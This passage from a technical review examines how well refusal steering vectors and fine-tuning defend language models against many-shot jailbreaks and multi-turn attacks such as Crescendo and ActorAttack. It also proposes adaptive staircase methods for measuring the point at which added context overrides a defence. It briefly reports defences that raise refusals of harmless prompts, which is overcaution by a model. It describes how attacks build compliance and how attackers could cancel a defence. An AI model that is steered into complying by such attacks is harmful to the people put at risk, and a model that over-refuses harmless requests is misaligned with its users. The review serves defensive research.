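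The first unit of steering adds 20 examples to the threshold and the second adds 28. Because examples have diminishing returns, an attacker needs more of them to cancel each additional unit of steering than the one before.

How the slope changes with m depends on the scale used for N. Steering shifts the curve sideways without changing its shape when the curve is plotted against the square root of N. It makes the curve steeper on a logarithmic scale, which is a common choice for plots of this kind, and shallower when N itself is used.

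Steering can make the override look either more gradual or more sudden, depending on how the context is increased, and both descriptions are correct. Without steering, compliance climbs from 10% to 90% between about 3 and 38 examples. With m = 2, the same climb runs from about 34 to 104. That takes twice as many extra examples (70 instead of 35), so the override looks more gradual to someone who adds examples one at a time. But the context has to grow only threefold instead of twelvefold, so the override looks more sudden to a tester who doubles the context each time.

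A claim that steering changed the slope therefore means little unless it specifies the scale used for N. Comparing the log-odds with and without steering at the same N is better because it doesn't require a scale. In the joint model, increasing m from 0 to 1 lowers the log-odds by 2 whether there are 4 examples or 400.

Suppose instead that the vector reduces k from 1 to 2/3 and changes nothing else. N50 again goes from 16 to 36, so we can't tell the two vectors apart from N50 alone. But the drop in log-odds is now 0 with no examples, 1.3 with 16 and 4 with 144. With no examples, this vector leaves compliance at 1.8%, while the one that subtracts a fixed amount from the log-odds cuts it to 0.25%.

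Floors and lapses can distort the comparison. If compliance levels off at 80% with and without steering, the raw log-odds in both conditions approach 1.4, so the gap between them shrinks to zero and steering appears to lose its effect. The experimenter has to estimate the floor and lapse rate first, then compare the underlying curves.

It's also possible to fix the context and vary the steering. Rearranging the joint model gives the strength that holds compliance at one half:

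m50 = (b + k·N^(1−δ))/a

With the numbers above, the required m is 1 at 36 examples, 3 at 100 and 6 at 256. A refusal vector that makes the model useless beyond m = 3 could not counteract 256 examples at any usable strength.

*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) fits four-parameter curves to the effect of a steering vector as its strength varies, one for ordinary chat and one for when the model works as an agent, then compares their midpoints. It fits a pair of curves only if each has at least five steering strengths that span at least a fourfold range and lie on both sides of the midpoint. Only one of 25 pairs in an earlier collection of experiments met these requirements, and the other 24 could not have shown reliably how far a curve had moved. The same requirements would apply to comparing curves across different amounts of adversarial context.

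### The persona experiment

The main test of the joint model used five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. For each persona, Bigelow and colleagues had 1,000 questions asking whether the model would make a given statement. The answer that matched the persona was "Yes" for half the questions and "No" for the other half, so a general tendency to say yes couldn't be mistaken for adopting the persona.

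They tested Llama 3.1 8B at 33 steering strengths and 25 context lengths, from 0 to 128 examples. For each combination, they drew 100 random sequences of examples, each with a random final question. They read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly from the model and averaged them across the 100 sequences. They fitted the joint model to 29 of the strengths, since the pattern doesn't hold when steering is very strong. This gave 725 averages per persona, to which they fitted only the four parameters a, b, k and δ.

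To check the predictions, they left out two or three neighbouring steering strengths at a time, fitted the model to the rest, and predicted the missing curves. They also compared the predicted and observed crossovers, where the crossover is the number of examples at which the persona becomes more likely than not (equivalent to N50 when there is no floor or lapse rate). They then repeated the analysis with other models.

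| Model | Correlation over the whole surface | Correlation for the crossover |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.98 | not given |

Two further tasks gave somewhat lower correlations. The correlation was 0.87 for traits that models tend to show anyway, such as an interest in science, and 0.96 for a task where the model had to learn scrambled labels for the mood of financial news. One model, phi-4-mini, was an exception because steering had no clear effect on it.

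Predicting hundreds of averages this closely with four parameters is a good result, but a high correlation over the whole surface is a weak test of whether steering leaves the slope unchanged. Llama 3.1 8B adopts these personas after fairly few examples, so much of the surface is a long plateau near 1, and any S-shaped curve that rises in roughly the right place will match it. For example, at the 25 context lengths in this experiment, the unsteered curve from the worked example has a correlation of 0.99 with a curve that has the same threshold but twice the slope.

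Bigelow and colleagues gave the plateaus less weight when fitting the parameters, which should improve the estimates. But this weighting doesn't help with the correlation they then computed over the whole surface.

The crossover correlation is more informative, because the plateaus don't contribute to it. But it would still be 1 if every prediction were exactly double the actual value. Most of the predictions were also interpolations. Between −1 and 1 the strengths were only 0.1 apart, so most of the missing curves had close neighbours on both sides.

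None of this directly tests whether steering changes the weight of context. The joint model uses a single k for all steering strengths, so it assumes that steering doesn't change k. One could test this directly by letting k vary with m and checking whether the predictions improve. The results make a large change in k unlikely, at least for personas and moderate steering, because such a change would have moved the crossovers away from where the model predicted.

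The evidence is weaker for refusal because the model only had to choose between two words. Persona answers also reached nearly 100% with enough examples, so leaving out the lapse rate caused less error than it might with a refusal vector.

### Sensitivity and criterion

The difference between slope and threshold is much like the difference between sensitivity and criterion in signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study tasks such as spotting a faint light. Sensitivity is how well an observer can tell two kinds of case apart, and the criterion is how much evidence the observer needs before saying yes.

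For example, suppose a model refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones. A vector that moves only the criterion might raise these rates to 98% and 50%. The model would then refuse more requests of both kinds but be no better at telling them apart. The general safety vector tested by Joad and colleagues, which blocked benign prompts along with harmful ones, looks like an extreme case.

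Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, measured the two separately for a different decision, whether to take an action. Their test, FLIPACT, gives the model a physical situation and a tool, and the model must decide whether using the tool is wise. Each action is scored by how much closer it brings the situation to normal. If a room is very dry (two steps from normal), a humidifier that adds two steps of moisture scores +2. An industrial dehumidifier that removes three steps would leave the room five steps from normal, so it scores −3. In a dangerously wet room, the dehumidifier scores +3 and the humidifier −2. Both rooms require the same knowledge about the tools, so the model can't do well without taking the state of the room into account.

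Dong and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to each model's rate of "Yes" answers against this score, although a simple step function fits about as well. The slope measures sensitivity, and the criterion is the score at which the curve crosses one half. Across 44 open models, sensitivity generally rose with size within a family, but the criterion followed a less regular pattern. Two releases of Mistral Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10, so the first acted only on strong evidence and the second tended to act on too little.

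Dong and colleagues then steered five models towards acting and tested them on When2Call, a benchmark in which a model decides whether to call a software tool. The criterion moved towards acting in all five. Mistral Small changed the most, going from calling a tool 37% of the time to 55%. In two models the effect was small and failed further checks. When the test was extended to 16 models, 11 moved significantly towards acting, but only four passed all the controls, which included comparisons with random vectors.

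This experiment can't show that steering leaves sensitivity unchanged, because Dong and colleagues considered only strengths that kept sensitivity within 25% of its original value. Their smaller test on FLIPACT avoids this problem. They used accuracy on half of the questions to choose the vector and its strength, then measured the effect on the other half. In two Qwen models, the standard measure of the criterion fell from 0.75 to 0.42 and from 0.57 to 0.39, while sensitivity changed by only −0.02 and +0.03.

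In a further experiment, Dong and colleagues trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves, so that the effect of steering became part of their parameters. The criterion moved towards acting in all four. Sensitivity, measured by the slope, didn't change significantly in any of them, but it may still have changed. In Mistral Small the slope fell from 0.59 to 0.42, and the measurement was too noisy to tell whether the fall was real. A stricter test could rule out a slope change larger than 0.12 in two of the models but not in the other two.

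Some of the shift in the criterion was a bias toward the word "Yes". When Dong and colleagues reversed the question, such as by asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, most of the shift reversed too. A refusal vector might similarly make a model more likely to open with "I'm sorry" without making it less likely to go on and help.

As in the persona experiment, steering mostly moved the point of change and had much less effect on the steepness. These results are less directly related to refusal, though, because the evidence in FLIPACT comes from the question itself rather than from a growing number of examples, and the vectors encouraged the models to act. In three of the models, most of the effect didn't depend on the refusal direction, since more than two thirds of it remained after Dong and colleagues removed the parts of the vector along that direction and two others.

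### Intercept and slope under fine-tuning

Researchers have studied refusal itself more closely under training than under steering. Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training raised C, the intercept of their power law, but not the exponent α. They also tried training aimed at the attack. They fine-tuned models to respond harmlessly to prompts containing up to ten harmful examples, then tested them with up to 30. The intercept rose again and the exponent hardly changed. Reinforcement learning that penalised harmful replies to such prompts gave the same result.

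Lowering the exponent α would be far more valuable than raising C. With K at zero, the power law is −log P = C·N^(−α). Suppose an attack works well enough once −log P falls to 1. With C = 8 and α = 0.5, that takes 64 examples. Doubling C raises the number to 256, but halving α raises it to 4,096. If α were zero, −log P would stay at 8 regardless of the number of examples.

An attacker can also undo a higher intercept. When Anil and colleagues combined the examples with another jailbreak, which told the model how to begin its answer, harmful replies became more likely at every context length they tested. If a refusal vector only takes a fixed amount off the log-odds, an attacker could presumably cancel it in the same way.

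Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. Their law also treats in-context learning as Bayesian. Let h be the probability of the next harmful reply if the conversation is a compliant one, r its probability if the conversation is a refusing one, and E how efficiently the model learns from each example. For two kinds of conversation, their law amounts to

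P = r + (h − r)·F, where the log-odds of F = b + N·E·ln(h/r)

This is the four-parameter curve from psychophysics, with a floor of r and a lapse rate of 1 − h. It's also the joint model without steering or diminishing returns. The prior b affects only the threshold, while E affects the slope.

Arora and colleagues fitted the law to Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. The training had lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour, but the model learned that behaviour from examples as easily as before. In small models trained on artificial data, light fine-tuning again mainly changed the prior. Heavier fine-tuning also reduced the models' ability to predict the unwanted behaviour. Larger models needed more training before the prior changed.

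Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) found in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* that training can flatten the slope. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations. Some were attacks containing 8 to 65 examples of an assistant misbehaving, followed by a proper final reply, and others were ordinary conversations. In half of the attacks, the examples used made-up labels for the user and the assistant instead of the model's official ones, as an attacker would have to if the company running the model removed official labels from users' text.

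They plotted the logarithm of −log P, averaged per token, against the logarithm of the number of examples. For a set of attacks that encouraged the model to insult the user, the slope went from −0.013 before training to 0.001 after it, so further examples no longer helped the attack. At 48 examples, one of the two language models that judged the replies rated 4% of them appropriate before training and 100% after. The trained model could still learn a harmless task from examples, and it refused fewer harmless requests than before.

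Ackerman and Panickssery think their training worked better because it included the made-up labels. The number of examples may also matter. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten examples and tested on up to 30, so their models had to generalise to longer attacks. Ackerman and Panickssery tested on up to 48, within their training range. Their model's context window was only 8,192 tokens, so they couldn't test hundreds of examples. For one set of harmful questions, where training only partly flattened the slope, they projected that jailbreaks would start to work again at about 256 examples.

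These two studies also measure "slope" on a log-log plot of −log P, not on a psychometric curve. On such a plot, a pure threshold shift can look like a change in slope. In the worked example, going from 1 to 16 examples divides −log P by 4.4 without steering but by only 2.4 with m = 1. The line is flatter with steering, even though each example adds the same amount to the log-odds in both cases.

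A threshold shift alone might explain a line that becomes somewhat flatter, as in the 256-example projection. A completely flat line, as with the insults, is harder to explain this way, because after a pure shift −log P would keep falling as examples were added. Neither study's figures convert directly into log-odds of compliance, since the probability of a long reply also depends on its wording. The evidence probably means that training usually moves the threshold, and that training on long attacks can also weaken the effect of each example, at least in one small model and up to the lengths it was trained on.

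Ackerman and Panickssery also looked for a steering vector that would have the same effect. Rather than a refusal vector, they tried vectors that might help the model distinguish its own words from user-supplied text, hoping it would stop treating the fake assistant's replies as a pattern to continue. In the joint model, this would reduce k rather than subtract a fixed amount from the log-odds. They varied the vector, the layer and the strength, but the steering either was too weak to affect the jailbreak or also disrupted the model's normal use of context.

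## How well does refusal steering hold up as adversarial context grows?

Much of the evidence on steering so far concerns personas and decisions to act. *Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) instead tested a refusal vector. The vector kept working when up to 65,536 tokens of neutral text preceded an attack, but it did little against an attacker who worked up to the harmful request over a conversation.

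They worked mainly with Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. They computed the vector as Arditi and colleagues did and added it at every token position. They tried strengths of 0.15, 0.3 and 0.5, and chose 0.3 because it gave the best defence while keeping refusals of harmless requests at a level they considered acceptable. On XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that sound alarming, the refusal rate rose from 5% to about 15%. Scores for general knowledge, mathematics, coding and tool use fell by less than two points each.

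### Neutral text

Lowet and Kurzeja compared steering with system prompts, which are instructions at the start of the context. With short prompts, two fixed jailbreak templates succeeded 56% of the time against the undefended model. Steering cut this to 22%. A system prompt containing a brief safety instruction cut it to 36%, and one containing a long summary of the values Anthropic sets out for its Claude models cut it to 13%.

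They then inserted text from *The Horse in History*, a 1908 book, between the instruction and the attack. The instructions lost their effect as the text grew longer, and eventually the model did worse with an instruction than without one. Steering remained effective at every length.

Their explanation is that a model pays less attention to its system prompt as the context grows, whereas a vector added at every position is always close to the request. That would explain why an instruction stops helping, but not why it makes matters worse, because a model that ignores its instruction should behave like a model that never had one.

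Filler also changed how often the attack succeeded without any defence, from 55% with no filler to 48% with 8,192 tokens and 64% with 65,536. A steered model therefore has to be compared with an unsteered one at the same length. Lowet and Kurzeja used only these two templates because filler changed the undefended model's response to their other attacks too much for a clear comparison. So the evidence that steering still works with added filler comes from one kind of attack.

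### Attacks that build up over a conversation

In the conversation tests, a larger model with its refusals removed acted as the attacker. In one attack, Crescendo, it began with an innocent topic, escalated over ten turns, and backtracked when the target model refused. In another, ActorAttack, it approached the harmful request through a series of related subjects and changed its plan after each reply.

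Lowet and Kurzeja also tested a trained alternative to the refusal vector. They had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 documents, mostly stories, in which an AI behaves as Anthropic's constitution for Claude recommends. They then trained an adapter, a small set of changes to the model's parameters, on these documents. They trained a second adapter on documents about careful workmanship that had no ethical content, and subtracted it from the first to remove side effects of training on synthetic text. The documents contained no jailbreaks.

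The table gives the attack success rates. The adapter's rates are averages over three training runs, and the last column gives the refusal vector's effect in log-odds.

| Attack | No defence | Refusal vector | Adapter | Change in log-odds from the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message, reworded request | 35% | 13% | 13% | −1.3 |
| One message, fixed templates | 56% | 22% | 1% | −1.5 |
| Up to 15 separate messages, refined each round | 44% | 4% | 3% | −3.0 |
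| Conversation (Crescendo) | 99% | 91% | 75% | −2.5 |
| Conversation (ActorAttack) | 95% | 88% | 59% | −0.9 |

The refusal vector lowered the success of the conversation attacks by only 7 or 8 percentage points, while the adapter lowered it by 24 and 36. But with the adapter, the model's pass rate on a coding benchmark fell from 46% to 25%, and it refused about 24% of the safe XSTest prompts. A stronger refusal vector would not have closed the gap. At every strength Lowet and Kurzeja tried for the two defences, the adapter gave a better trade-off between blocking conversation attacks and answering harmless requests. Three other small models gave broadly similar results, with smaller and more variable effects.

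The vector may have done poorly against the conversation attacks because they included a history in which the model had already gone along with the attacker. Length is an unlikely explanation, since a conversation of about ten turns probably contains far fewer than 65,536 tokens, and steering still worked with that much filler. The attacker's ability to adapt isn't enough to explain the result either. In the attack with 15 separate messages, the attacker also learned from the model's replies, but the model received each message with no history, and steering cut the success rate to 4%. The conversation attacks differ from the others in more ways than this, so the comparison is only suggestive.

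The last column suggests that the vector was no weaker in conversations. Its effects there, −2.5 and −0.9, span much the same range as its effects on the other attacks. The conversations had moved the model so far towards compliance that an effect of the usual size couldn't bring it back to refusing. One would expect this if steering subtracts a roughly fixed amount from the log-odds.

These conversions are rough. The 99% rate corresponds to about two failed attacks in 259, so its log-odds could easily be off by 1 in either direction. The attacker also had several attempts at each request, so the rates aren't the chance that any single reply complies. But the conversions do give a sense of how much more steering would be necessary. Before steering, ActorAttack had log-odds of about 2.9. If the push grows in proportion to the steering strength, bringing this down to zero would take a strength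 of about 0.9. Lowet and Kurzeja tested strengths only up to 0.5, and at 0.3 the model was already refusing 15% of safe prompts.

### Dilution and evidence

A long context can weaken a defence in two ways. It can dilute the defence, either by separating it from the request or just by giving the model more text to process. It can also supply evidence for compliance, such as examples of a compliant assistant. Each harmful example adds both tokens and evidence, so a curve of compliance against the number of examples doesn't show which effect overrode the steering.

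To measure dilution, an experimenter needs to keep the attack the same and vary the amount of neutral text. To measure evidence, the experimenter needs to keep the length the same and vary the number of harmful examples. If each example is 150 tokens long, four conditions would be enough for a basic test:

| Harmful examples | Tokens of neutral text | Total tokens before the request |
|---|---|---|
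| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 9,600 | 9,600 |
| 16 | 7,200 | 9,600 |
| 64 | 0 | 9,600 |

Comparing the empty context with 9,600 tokens of neutral text measures the effect of dilution, and comparing the three longer contexts with each other measures the effect of evidence. Running all four contexts with and without the refusal vector would show whether dilution or evidence changes how much steering helps.

The neutral text should come before the harmful examples. If it came after them, it would separate them from the request and might weaken their effect. Harmless questions and answers would make poor filler, because Dai and Patel found that they can lower compliance by themselves. Ordinary prose is probably better, as long as the experimenter also measures its effect on the unsteered model.

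Conversations need a different control because the attacker reacts to the model's replies. A steered model and an unsteered one therefore end up in conversations with different amounts of evidence. The experimenter could record one conversation, give it to both models through the last request, and score only the final reply. This would hold the evidence fixed, but it would no longer measure how well an attacker can adapt to steering.

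The position of a defence can matter even when the amount of evidence stays the same. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, defended Llama 3.1 8B with a single example of a refused request. Without it, an attack made up of many harmful examples succeeded 63.5% of the time. The rate fell to 58.0% with the refusal at the start of the context, 42.5% with it in the middle, and 4.2% with it after the attacker's request. The last figure may overstate the defence's effect, because the final question the model saw already had an answer. The difference between the start and the middle doesn't have this problem, and it agrees with the padding test that a defence written into the context works less well the further it is from the request.

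### Steering against many examples

Ackerman and Panickssery tried three vectors against many-example jailbreaks. The vectors were meant to help the model tell its own words from the user's, not to make it refuse. One came from their earlier work on how a model recognises text it has written. Another was the difference between the model's activations on the markers that open user turns and those that open assistant turns, and the third was the same difference for the text inside those turns. None of them reduced the jailbreaks without also disrupting the model's normal use of context.

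Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that these vectors acted as noise because the model had never seen them in training. To test this, they fine-tuned the model with the vectors in place, but this didn't reliably beat fine-tuning alone, which had already flattened the power-law slope. Next they trained the model on exercises it could solve only by using the vectors. In one, it saw a list of random tokens, half carrying the user vector and half the assistant vector, and had to repeat the tokens with the assistant vector. The model learned to do this perfectly, and the skill carried over to very similar exercises, but not at all to refusing many-example jailbreaks.

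Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, because a model that could tell from the vectors whose text it was reading still didn't use this to discount the harmful examples. The deeper problem may be that a model learns from harmful examples in much the same way as from useful ones, which would make it hard for a vector to suppress one kind of learning without suppressing the other.

This failure is weak evidence about how well a refusal vector would work, because the vector only has to outweigh what the model learns from the examples, not prevent the learning.

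### How examples move a request towards compliance

Chen and colleagues studied how harmful examples change the model's activations. They first made a two-dimensional map of the activations for harmful and harmless prompts, each presented alone, using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They then plotted where a harmful request landed on the map when 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples came before it.

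In both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the request started among the harmful prompts, moved steadily away as the number of examples grew, and was on the harmless side at 16 examples. Chen and colleagues call this drift "near-linear" and conclude that each example adds a small, consistent displacement.

The straight path in the plot doesn't establish that every example moves the request equally far, because steps along a straight line can differ in length. The number of examples also doubles at each step, so evenly spaced points would mean that the second example had as much effect as the last eight together. The next table shows how much of the total drift between 1 and 16 examples would be complete at each stage under three rules.

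| Harmful examples | Equal step per example | Square root of N | Logarithm of N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 7% | 14% | 25% |
| 4 | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| 8 | 47% | 61% | 75% |
| 16 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the drift were linear in N, more than half of it would happen between 8 and 16 examples. All three rules put the points in the right order, so choosing between them would require measuring the distances between points. Since Anil and colleagues and Bigelow and colleagues both found diminishing returns in behaviour, an equal step for each added example would be surprising.

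The theory behind the claim is also inconclusive. Chen and colleagues argue that reading harmful examples has an effect like briefly fine-tuning the model on them. But their formula for the displacement averages the effects of the N examples rather than summing them. If the examples are similar, the average is about the same for 16 as for 1, so the formula as written predicts hardly any growth. With a sum, each example would add about the same displacement, but then diminishing returns would need a separate explanation.

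The plot compares different numbers of harmful examples, and 16 examples take up much more of the context than one. Without a control that uses neutral text of the same length, some of the drift could also come from dilution by the longer context.

Even so, the drift suggests how steering and context might compete. If the refusal vector points opposite to the drift, steering would move the request a fixed distance towards refusal, and the examples would gradually move it back towards compliance. They would override the steering once they had cancelled that shift. This is a guess, since Chen and colleagues didn't add a steering vector, and this kind of map doesn't prove that a request's position causes the model to comply.

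Their success rates also suggest that compliance can level off well below 100%. The attack on Llama 3.1 8B peaked at 63.5% success with 64 examples and did no better with up to 256. The lapse rate on these requests may therefore be around 0.36 even without steering. Anyone who measured a similar ceiling with a refusal vector in place would need to compare it with this baseline before attributing it to the vector.

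### Gated and brief steering

Some systems steer only when a detector, or gate, switches on. This spares harmless requests, but the defence then depends on the gate still working in a long context. In *ALTSTEER*, the gate switches on when the activations, averaged over all layers, point in the direction of the refusal vector. It switched on for 93.0% of 200 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B when each was sent alone, and for 89.5% when each followed a harmless question on a related topic and the model's answer. The drop is small, but the added turn was short and contained no evidence for compliance, and the test measured the gate rather than the model's replies. If harmful examples move a request away from the refusal direction, as the drift suggests they might, they could also stop a gate like this from switching on.

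In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) obtained strong results in short contexts with a gated refusal vector. It cut the success rate of an attack that dictates how the reply should begin from 98% to 14% in Mistral 7B and from 98% to 5% in Falcon-Mamba 7B, which has a different architecture. It was less effective against role-play attacks on Falcon-Mamba, cutting their success rate from 81.5% to 30%. Without the gate, steering blocked just as many attacks on Falcon-Mamba, but the model refused 86% of harmless prompts instead of 12%.

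Bosco and Srinivasan found that returning a fixed refusal whenever the detector fired worked as well as applying the vector, so the vector added no protection beyond the detector's. The detector kept firing when they appended up to 256 sentences to dilute the request, which is encouraging, but this again tests length rather than evidence.

In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) added steering vectors for only one or five tokens, starting at the last token of the prompt. This kept much of the effect that steering the whole reply has on harmful requests, and did less damage to the model's general abilities. It probably works because a model that has begun with "Sorry" tends to carry on refusing.

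They didn't test brief steering against a growing adversarial context, where it might behave quite differently. A vector added only at the end of the prompt doesn't change how the model processes the earlier examples. Lowet and Kurzeja applied their vector to the whole context, so it could also have changed how the model processed the attack. The two methods could therefore have different thresholds even if they worked equally well on a request with no context before it.

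### The missing curve

None of the studies discussed so far fits a full psychometric curve to a refusal vector against increasing adversarial context. Anil and colleagues varied the number of harmful examples, as did Dai and Patel, but neither study used a vector. Bigelow and colleagues varied examples and steering together, but for personas. Lowet and Kurzeja came closest for refusal, but they varied context length only with neutral text, and for attacks that built up evidence they report one success rate per attack at each strength. These results therefore include no N50 for a refusal vector and no direct measurement of how the curve's slope or lapse rate changes with m.

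Conversation attacks could give a rough curve for each steering strength. An experimenter would record the turn at which each attack first succeeded, then plot the share of requests broken by the end of each turn. The attacker's adaptation would still affect the curve, so a number of turns wouldn't be a fixed dose of evidence the way a number of examples is.

Fixed sets of harmful examples would give a cleaner curve but take more compute. Testing 100 requests at seven context amounts, with no steering and at three steering strengths, requires 2,800 replies, many of them to very long prompts. Repeating each condition with neutral text would roughly double that number.

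## How can an adaptive procedure find the threshold with few trials?

The experiment would need 2,800 replies partly because it tests every steering strength at the same context amounts, most of them far from the threshold. An adaptive procedure uses the replies so far to choose the next context amount, so most trials help locate the threshold. The evidence for these procedures comes from human volunteers and simulated observers, so it applies to refusal only by analogy.

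### The cost of fixed levels

In the simplest design, the experimenter picks a set of context amounts in advance and runs the same number of trials at each. How much a trial reveals about the threshold depends on the compliance probability P at that context amount. For a logistic curve with a known slope and no floor or lapses, n trials at one context amount locate the threshold with a standard error of

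1/(s·√(n·P(1 − P)))

P(1 − P) is largest when P is one half, so the best place to test is at the threshold. With s = 1 and 100 trials there, the standard error of the threshold estimate is 1/√25, or 0.2, on the square-root scale. For a threshold of 36 examples (6 on that scale), the 95% interval runs from 5.6 to 6.4, which is about 31 to 41 examples.

An experimenter can't put every trial at the threshold without already knowing where it is. If the trials are instead spread evenly over 0, 4, 16, 36, 64, 100 and 144 examples, matching the precision of 100 trials at the threshold takes 350 trials, 50 at each level. The 200 trials at 0, 4, 100 and 144 examples supply only 8% of the information about the threshold. They are the ones that reveal the floor and the lapse rate, but 200 is a lot of trials for that purpose.

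Levitt (1971), in *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics*, lists other weaknesses of fixed levels. The experimenter often needs a preliminary experiment to find the right range, and slope estimates from small samples are highly variable and can be badly biased. Levitt also argues that a simple estimate from well-placed trials is far better than a sophisticated estimate from badly placed ones.

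The best place to put trials depends on whether the experimenter wants to estimate the threshold, the slope, or both. Trials at the midpoint give a lot of information about the threshold but almost none about the slope. For a curve based on the normal distribution, which is very similar to the logistic, Levitt's compromise is to test where the response rates are about 16% and 84%. This gives roughly 70% of the maximum information about each parameter.

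### The simple staircase

The simplest adaptive procedure is the up-down staircase. If the model refuses, the next trial has one step more context, and if it complies, the next trial has one step less. Here is an invented run that starts at 81 examples, with a step of 1 on the square-root scale:

| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
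| Harmful examples | 81 | 64 | 49 | 36 | 49 | 36 | 25 | 36 | 49 | 36 | 49 |
| Complied? | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes |

A reversal is a trial where the direction changes. This run has six, at 36, 49, 25, 49, 36 and 49 examples. Levitt recommends continuing until there are at least six or eight reversals, and describes a simple estimate that averages an even number of them. The square roots of these six values average 6.33, which squares to about 40 examples.

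That estimate is rough. Even if all 11 trials had been exactly at the threshold, the 95% interval would run from about 27 to 56 examples. But once a staircase gets near the threshold, it stays near it. With s = 1 and steps of 1, about 83% of its trials fall within one step of the threshold, and the average trial is about 80% as informative as one at the threshold, compared with 29% in the seven-level design.

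If the steps are too large, many trials land far from the threshold, and if they're too small, the staircase needs many trials to reach it. Levitt's solution is to start with large steps and shrink them as the test goes on.

### Aiming at other compliance rates

A simple staircase converges on the amount of context at which the model is equally likely to comply or refuse. A safety evaluator may care more about the amount at which compliance reaches 10%, since a defence that fails one time in ten is already inadequate for most purposes.

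Levitt's transformed rules reach other targets by waiting for several replies before changing the level. For example, the experimenter could add context only after two refusals in a row, and remove it after any compliance. The staircase then balances where two refusals in a row have a probability of one half:

(1 − p)² = 0.5, so p = 0.293

Requiring four refusals in a row lowers the target to 15.9%. Six in a row lowers it to 10.9% and seven to 9.4%, so no rule of this kind can target exactly 10%.

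Kaernbach (1991), in *Simple adaptive testing with the weighted up-down method*, proposed a simpler way, which is to change the level after every trial but make the steps up and down different sizes. Let U be the step up after a refusal and D the step down after compliance. At a context amount where the compliance probability is p, the average change is

U(1 − p) − D·p

Setting this to zero gives the balance point:

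p = U/(U + D)

When there is less context than at the balance point, refusals are more common and the staircase adds context on average. Above the balance point it removes context on average, so it tends to return to that point from either side.

*Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator* (Lilljebjörn, Kharrazi and colleagues, 2026) used the same derivation to test how well truck-driving experts could detect differences in acceleration. The staircase's step up after a wrong answer was twice its step down after a right one, so it targeted 67% correct.

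In Kaernbach's simulations, weighted steps produced about 5% less error than the rule that waits for two responses, or the same error with about 10% fewer trials. That is a small gain. The freedom to choose any target is more useful here, although low targets are expensive:

| Target compliance | Step up : step down | Average trials per compliance at the target | Information per trial, compared with the 50% point |
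|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 : 1 | 2 | 100% |
| 25% | 1 : 3 | 4 | 75% |
| 10% | 1 : 9 | 10 | 36% |
| 1% | 1 : 99 | 100 | 4% |

Targeting 10% compliance is possible but awkward. On a curve with a threshold of 36 examples, s = 1 and no floor or lapses, compliance reaches 10% at about 14 examples. If the step up is 0.25 on the square-root scale, the step down is 2.25, so a single compliance at 14 examples sends the next trial to about 2 examples. It then takes nine refusals to return to 14.

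A 1% target is impractical. Each isolated compliance produces two reversals, one when the level drops and another when it starts to rise again. Six to eight reversals would therefore take 300 to 400 trials, and the result would depend on only three or four compliant replies. If the step up is 0.1, the step down is 9.9, which takes any context of fewer than 98 examples back to zero. And if the model's compliance rate has a floor of 2%, it never gets as low as 1% at any level.

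A staircase whose steps shrink as testing goes on may help with moderately low targets. In the simulations in *Small-sample characterization of stochastic approximation staircases in forced-choice adaptive threshold estimation*, such staircases were reliable for targets far from the midpoint and did better than staircases with fixed steps. But shrinking the steps doesn't make compliant replies more frequent.

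### Staircases and lapses

A staircase converges on a raw compliance rate, so the floor and the lapse rate affect where it settles. In the earlier worked example, with a floor of 0.02 and a lapse rate of 0.20, a staircase aimed at 50% would settle near 42 examples, although N50 is 36.

If λ is more than one half, a staircase aimed at 50% never settles. Suppose λ is 0.6. Compliance can't rise above 40%, so at least 60% of replies are non-compliant at every context amount. With equal steps up and down, the staircase climbs on average at least 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 steps per trial. Suppose it starts at 36 examples and each step up adds 1 to the square root of the number of examples. After 100 trials, it would on average have climbed at least 20 steps, to 676 examples. It would keep climbing until the context window was full.

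The target has to lie between g and 1 − λ. An experimenter who suspects a high lapse rate could aim at 25%, which works for any λ below 0.75. Setting a maximum context length also makes sense. If the model refuses 20 times in a row at that length, the experimenter can be about 95% confident that its compliance rate there is below 14%. The experimenter should then conclude that the steering held up to that length and report no threshold.

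Averaging reversals is also a poor way to analyse data that contain lapses. *Psychophysics with children* (Manning, Jones and colleagues, 2018) compared fixed levels, a staircase and QUEST, an older Bayesian method that estimates only the threshold and assumes values for the slope and lapse rate. In the study, 70 children aged 6 to 9 and 19 adults judged which of two dot patterns was moving faster. The children made more mistakes than the adults on very easy trials, as expected if they lapsed more often.

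Manning and colleagues then simulated an observer with a true threshold of 0.97 degrees per second who answered at random on up to 40% of trials. The table shows how much each method's own threshold estimate exceeded the one from a curve fitted afterwards to the same trials.

| Method's own estimate | Excess with no random answers | Excess with 40% random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average of staircase reversals | 0.06 | 0.56 |
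| QUEST's most probable threshold | 0.19 | 2.57 |

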